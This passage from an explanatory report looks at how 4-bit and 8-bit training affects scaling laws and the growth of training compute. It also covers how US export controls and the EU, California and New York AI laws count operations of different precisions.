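|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 16 | 13.2 |
| 7 | 18.3 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 6.1 |

The best precision is around 7 or 8 bits for any compute budget, because the best choice is always the precision that gives the largest number of effective parameters per bit. If a developer has fixed the model's size in advance, however, the best precision rises slowly as the budget grows.

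A large drop in effective parameters can raise a model's loss only slightly. For a model with 12 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the fitted constants predict a loss of 2.818 at 8 bits and 2.868 at 4 bits, a rise of 1.8 percent. Nvidia measured a rise of just over 1.5 percent for a model of that size. The agreement must be partly luck, because Kumar and colleagues fitted the law to models with at most 220 million parameters and 26 billion tokens, used different data from Nvidia, and warn that their constants are unlikely to carry over. Still, the calculation shows why a gap of 1 or 2 percent in loss does not prove that 4-bit operations are nearly as good as 8-bit ones.

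### Later revisions

Kumar and colleagues used integers, which are simpler to analyse than the floating-point formats that developers train with. In *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), researchers at Tencent and several universities trained 366 models and found that the earlier law fitted very short floating-point formats badly. (Kumar and colleagues had found a good fit for floating-point weights under standard splits between exponent and mantissa, so the disagreement is mainly about unusual formats.) The new law adds a penalty to the loss:

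penalty = (*D*^β / *N*^α) × log₂ *block size* / (γ × (exponent bits + 0.5)^δ × (mantissa bits + 0.5)^ν)

The block size is how many numbers share a scale factor. It is 16 for NVFP4 and 32 for MXFP4. The base-2 logarithms of these sizes are 4 and 5, so under the formula NVFP4's penalty is 20 percent smaller than MXFP4's. In Nvidia's experiment, the gap was 40 percent smaller. NVFP4's more precise scale factors, which the formula leaves out, could explain the rest of the difference.

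The penalty for low precision grows with the amount of training data, so beyond some number of tokens, more training makes the model worse. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model stayed close to its FP8 counterpart through 10 trillion tokens, so any such limit for Nvidia's recipe seems to be higher than that. The Tencent group estimated that precisions between 4 and 8 bits give the best value for money.

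*QuEST* (2025) puts the best trade-off even lower, at around 4 bits. It describes a training method that works with weights and activations as short as one bit, but rounds numbers only in the forward pass. The backward pass, about two-thirds of the arithmetic, stays in higher precision, so the method saves much less in training than in running the finished model.

*Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) used 4-bit numbers in both the forward and backward passes. It models rounding in the forward pass as a reduction in the effective number of parameters, and rounding in the backward pass as a reduction in the effective amount of data. If the data efficiency were 0.7, the developer would need 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as many tokens. The paper assumes that 4-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as 8-bit, so training would still take only 71 percent as long as in 8-bit, provided the forward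 pass lost few effective parameters. By the paper's fit, 4-bit training might have been the best choice for models such as Llama 3.

That conclusion is based mainly on models with 30 to 200 million parameters. Agrusa and colleagues, who include two of Quartet's developers, later found that larger models still need some layers in higher precision. This is evidence against fully 4-bit training with current methods, but it is compatible with mostly 4-bit training.

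The idea of effective parameters is still in use after these revisions. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) applies it to models whose weights have very few bits. The theory does not explain the fitted curves. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) derives scaling laws for a much simpler kind of model, and describes the understanding of low-precision scaling as still "predominantly empirical".

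Epoch AI's decision to apply no multiplier is sensible because the value of a 4-bit operation depends on the recipe, the format and the length of the run. Any fixed multiplier would soon be out of date. The discount for a good 4-bit recipe is also likely to be less than a factor of two, which is smaller than the uncertainty of Epoch AI's most confident estimates.

### One-off gains and lasting growth

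Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. It has grown about 10,000-fold in total.

Shorter numbers can contribute to this growth because they let a chip do more operations per second. The table gives upper limits on the share of growth from three possible changes since 2020, assuming that training sped up as much as peak speed did. The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale.

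| Change of format | Gain in peak | Share of the 10,000-fold growth | Yearly growth without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit to FP8 | 2 times | 8% | 4.4 times |
| 16-bit to FP4, on a B300 | 6 times | 19% | 3.7 times |
| FP32 to FP8, from the V100's FP32 rate | 16 times | 30% | 3.1 times |

The first row is the most realistic for the whole period. Many leading developers had already moved to 16 bits by 2020. Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest 4-bit run in the published results above, used less than a seventieth of the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimated for xAI's Grok 4. Precision therefore probably accounts for less than a tenth of the growth, although secrecy about recent models makes this uncertain.

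An earlier breakdown by Epoch AI gives another upper limit on how much shorter number formats have contributed to the growth in training compute. Since 2018, hardware speed has grown by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of training runs by 1.53. Hardware speed accounts for about 27 percent of the combined growth, and that share includes gains from better chips as well as from shorter formats. Starting the analysis in 2017 raises the hardware factor to 1.6. One possible reason is the move from FP32 to 16-bit matrix units at about that time, a one-time jump that raised the average annual growth.

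A forecaster can easily mistake such a step for a trend. Suppose that chips get 1.4 times faster each year in any given format, and that developers switch from 16 bits to 8 over two years, which doubles the chips' speed. Speed then grows by 1.4 × √2, or about 2 times, in each of those years. A forecaster who extended that rate for four more years would predict a 15-fold gain, but without another change of format the gain would be just under fourfold. For the forecast to be right, developers would have to go from 8 bits to 4 and then to 2 in those four years.

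The switch to a lower precision is usually slow enough to look like steady progress. Epoch AI found that FP16 and BF16 each took about three years to reach half of new models and up to five to become the default. If FP8 follows that pattern, it would become standard by around 2028. A doubling spread over four years adds 19 percent to each year's growth until the switch is complete.

If halving the number of bits doubles the speed, it is equivalent to at most about five months of growth in training compute at the current rate. All four halvings from 16 bits to 1 would be equivalent to less than two years of growth. A developer who already trains mostly in 4 bits has at most two halvings left, or about ten months of growth, and no one has yet trained a large model with both the forward and backward passes in fewer than 4 bits.

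## How export rules and AI laws count operations

US export controls on AI chips count a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. Laws on AI models in the European Union, California and New York count the two equally. An older US measure for computers counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, so it excludes both.

### Total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, rates AI chips by total processing performance (TPP). The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, gives the formula:

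TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Data sheets count each step as two operations, so TPP is the data-sheet peak, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. The peak has to exclude structured sparsity. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication, even if the chip adds up the products in FP32. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest value among them.

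The H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 teraflops, and 989 × 16 = 15,824. Its FP8 peak is 1,979 teraflops, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The two products match, apart from rounding, because the chip's speed doubles when the number of bits halves. The products differ on several newer chips.

| Chip | FP64 peak × 64 | 16-bit peak × 16 | FP8 peak × 8 | FP4 peak × 4 | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 4,288 | 15,824 | 15,832 | – | 15,832 |
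| Nvidia B200 | 2,368 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 80 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 54,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2,112 | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 5,030 | 40,272 | 40,264 | 40,264 | 60,396 |
| AMD MI455X | 320 | 80,480 | 160,800 | 161,200 | 161,200 |

The B300's TPP is 50 percent higher than the B200's, entirely because its FP4 arithmetic is faster. A developer who trains in BF16 or FP8 would get no more operations per second from it. Rubin's TPP is 8.8 times the H100's, although its peak 16-bit speed is only four times as high.

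The MI355X's TPP comes from FP6, a six-bit format that isn't in the table. The chip runs FP6 at its FP4 rate of 10,066 teraflops, so its TPP is 10,066 × 6 = 60,396. FP6 has had little use in training, but the rule takes the highest product whether or not anyone uses the format.

### The chip thresholds

The Federal Register sets out two groups of controlled chips, with the stricter controls on the first. Both depend on TPP and on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. (Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area.)

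| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 300 teraflops at 16 bits or 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, is just above that threshold, with 312 teraflops at 16 bits and a TPP of 4,992. The density tests cover smaller chips that a buyer could combine to get the same total. Chips that are not for data centres fall outside both groups if their TPP is below 4,800.

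In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a much higher threshold for deciding licence applications. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China and Macau. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and must already have been on sale in the United States.

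The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so it qualifies easily. The MI325X has a 16-bit peak of about 1,307 teraflops, which gives a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. The B200's TPP is far above the limit.

The memory limit covers a factor that matters for running trained models but that TPP leaves out. TPP normally uses the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, but for these exports the January rule requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample of the chips and confirm their specifications.

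### The limit on remote access

The newest limit applies to data centres. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent controlled chips abroad even if it could not import them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that its export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau said it shared a commenter's concern that cloud services could bypass the chip controls.

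The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, in one data centre or across several linked ones. Recommender systems for shops and social media are exempt.

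Dividing 12,000,000 by the number of bits gives the most computing the limit allows without a licence: 0.75 exaflops at 16 bits, 1.5 at 8 bits or 3 at 4 bits. A customer may get less in the format it uses.

| Chip | Most chips within the limit | Combined 16-bit peak (exaflops) | Combined FP8 peak (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 757 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 222 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 85 | 0.34 | 1.5 |

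A customer who trains in BF16 could therefore rent more than twice as much computing power by choosing H100s over Rubins. The limit would allow one rack of 72 Rubins, which has a TPP of about 10 million, but not two. Running at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, 757 H100s would take about 13 months to do 10^25 operations, the threshold for the EU's strictest rules on AI models.

The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies. It formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide and controlled the weights of some AI models. The bureau had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. Morrison Foerster's list of the November changes includes no new TPP formula and no change to the 4,800 threshold.

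### Adjusted peak performance

The United States weighted operations by their length in bits before it controlled exports of AI chips. In the 1990s, its export rules used a measure called composite theoretical performance, which multiplied each processing speed by 1/3 + bits/96. This gave a 64-bit operation a weight of 1 and an 8-bit operation a weight of about 0.42.

In 2006 the US government replaced its old formula for computer performance with adjusted peak performance (APP), which counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. APP multiplies the speed of vector processors by 0.9 and that of other processors by 0.3. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), an interagency group had concluded that the old formula rated cheap, widely available computers as highly as the specialized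 vector machines that mattered more for national security. The old formula also counted operations on shorter numbers.

| Length of the numbers | Composite theoretical performance | APP | TPP | AI training laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 bits | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 16 bits | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8 bits | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 4 bits | 0.375 | 0 | 0.0625 | 1 |

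The table gives the weight of one operation relative to a 64-bit one, and leaves out APP's separate factors for vector and other processors.

APP suited a time when governments worried mainly about weapons simulations, but it would be a poor control on AI chips. Replacing a computer's H100s with B300s would cut its APP by 98 percent and more than triple its TPP.

A separate control on supercomputers has a similar weakness. It applies to machines with a peak of at least 100 petaflops in FP64 or 200 in FP32 that fit within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). About 1,500 H100s reach the FP64 limit, but it would take 80,000 B300s or 20,000 MI455Xs. The FP32 limit partly makes up for this, since about 640 MI455Xs reach it. The definition does not mention emulation. A machine would need about 3,000 Rubin chips to reach 100 petaflops at their native FP64 peak of 33 teraflops, but only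 500 at Nvidia's emulated figure of 200 teraflops.

When a commenter objected that the supercomputer threshold was easy to reach, the bureau replied that the definition was clear enough. It also explained that computers linked over long distances through the internet do not count as one supercomputer. The 2026 rule on remote access is broader in this respect, because data centres that share work over digital links can count as one.

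### Laws that count training operations

AI laws use the total number of operations in training to decide which models need the most scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The rules for such models have applied since August 2025. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

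The EU AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". It sets no minimum bit length, so an FP4 multiplication counts as much as an FP64 one. Taken literally, the definition also covers storing a number, which the usual estimates of training compute leave out.

The Act is less clear about integer operations. It describes floating-point numbers as integers of fixed precision multiplied by a power of a fixed base. INT8 numbers that share a power-of-two scale factor arguably fit that description, but plain INT8 numbers do not. A developer who trained mostly in plain INT8 could therefore claim to have done few floating-point operations. This has probably made little difference so far, because INT8 is harder to train with than FP8.

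California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, avoids the problem by counting "integer or floating-point operations". It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 of them, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 counted "computational operations" and gave integer and floating-point operations as examples. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law and set a start date of January 2027.

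The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers estimate training compute by either standard method, from the model or from the hardware. Precision affects only the hardware method. The guidelines call for an estimate within 30 percent of the true figure. Using the FP8 peak with a utilization figure typical of BF16 can make an estimate 43 percent too high, which is outside that margin.

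Recomputing the forward pass to save memory adds about a third to the number of operations, so chips could perform almost 1.07 × 10^26 operations to train a model that needed 8 × 10^25. SB 53 does not specify which of the two figures to compare with its threshold.

### One training run under both approaches

Suppose a company trains a model in BF16 on 10,000 B300s for 90 days. At 40 percent of peak, the chips do 7.0 × 10^25 operations. The company then trains a second model in FP4 on the same chips for the same time. If FP4 doubles the speed, as it did in Nvidia's test of matrix multiplication on a B300, the second run does 1.4 × 10^26 operations. This assumes that all the arithmetic is in FP4, although real 4-bit runs keep some layers in a longer format.

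| | BF16 run | FP4 run |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 7.0 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Operations × bits | 1.1 × 10^27 | 5.6 × 10^26 |
| Over the EU's 10^25 | yes | yes |
| Over the 10^26 in California and New York | no | yes |
| Combined TPP of the chips | 540 million | 540 million |

The plain count doubles, the count weighted by bits halves, and the TPP stays the same because it depends only on the chips. The result under the American state laws also depends on the actual speed-up. With the 20 percent speed-up reported for the small model Dory, the FP4 run would total 8.4 × 10^25 operations and stay below the threshold.

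Neither count tracks model quality exactly. In Nvidia's 2025 experiments, an operation in its FP4 format was worth very roughly 0.63 of a BF16 operation. On that basis, the FP4 run is equivalent to 8.8 × 10^25 BF16 operations, about a quarter more than the BF16 run. The plain count exaggerates that gain. The weighted count is further off, because it puts the FP4 run at half the size of the BF16 run, even though the FP4 run would probably produce the better model.

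### Weighting by bits or counting plainly

The best reason to weight operations by bits is that it rates hardware fairly: the same circuits on a chip like the H100 can do one 16-bit operation or two 8-bit ones, and the chip gets the same rating either way. Kumar and colleagues weighted operations the same way in their scaling law.

A limit on peak speed that is not weighted by precision can give very different results for the same machine. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the reporting threshold for computing clusters at 10^20 "integer or floating-point operations" per second. A cluster needs about 44,000 B300s to reach that speed at 16 bits, but only about 7,400 in FP4. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

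The case for counting every operation equally, regardless of precision, is stronger for finished training runs. Epoch AI counts this way in its database, and evidence on 8-bit training supports that choice. Mishra and colleagues' MXFP8 model performed almost as well as its BF16 counterpart, but giving 8-bit operations half weight would have cut its counted training compute to about half that of the BF16 model.

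Weighting operations by precision would also help developers avoid a training threshold. If a law counted a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, a company training in FP4 could do almost four times as many operations before the law applied. If the law counted every operation equally, switching formats would not lower the total for the same model and data.

Plain counting may still put somewhat weaker models over the threshold if they are trained in 4-bit precision. But the error is likely to be less than a factor of two, and lawmakers can correct for it by adjusting the threshold. The AI Act lets the Commission change the Act's threshold as hardware and algorithms improve, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.
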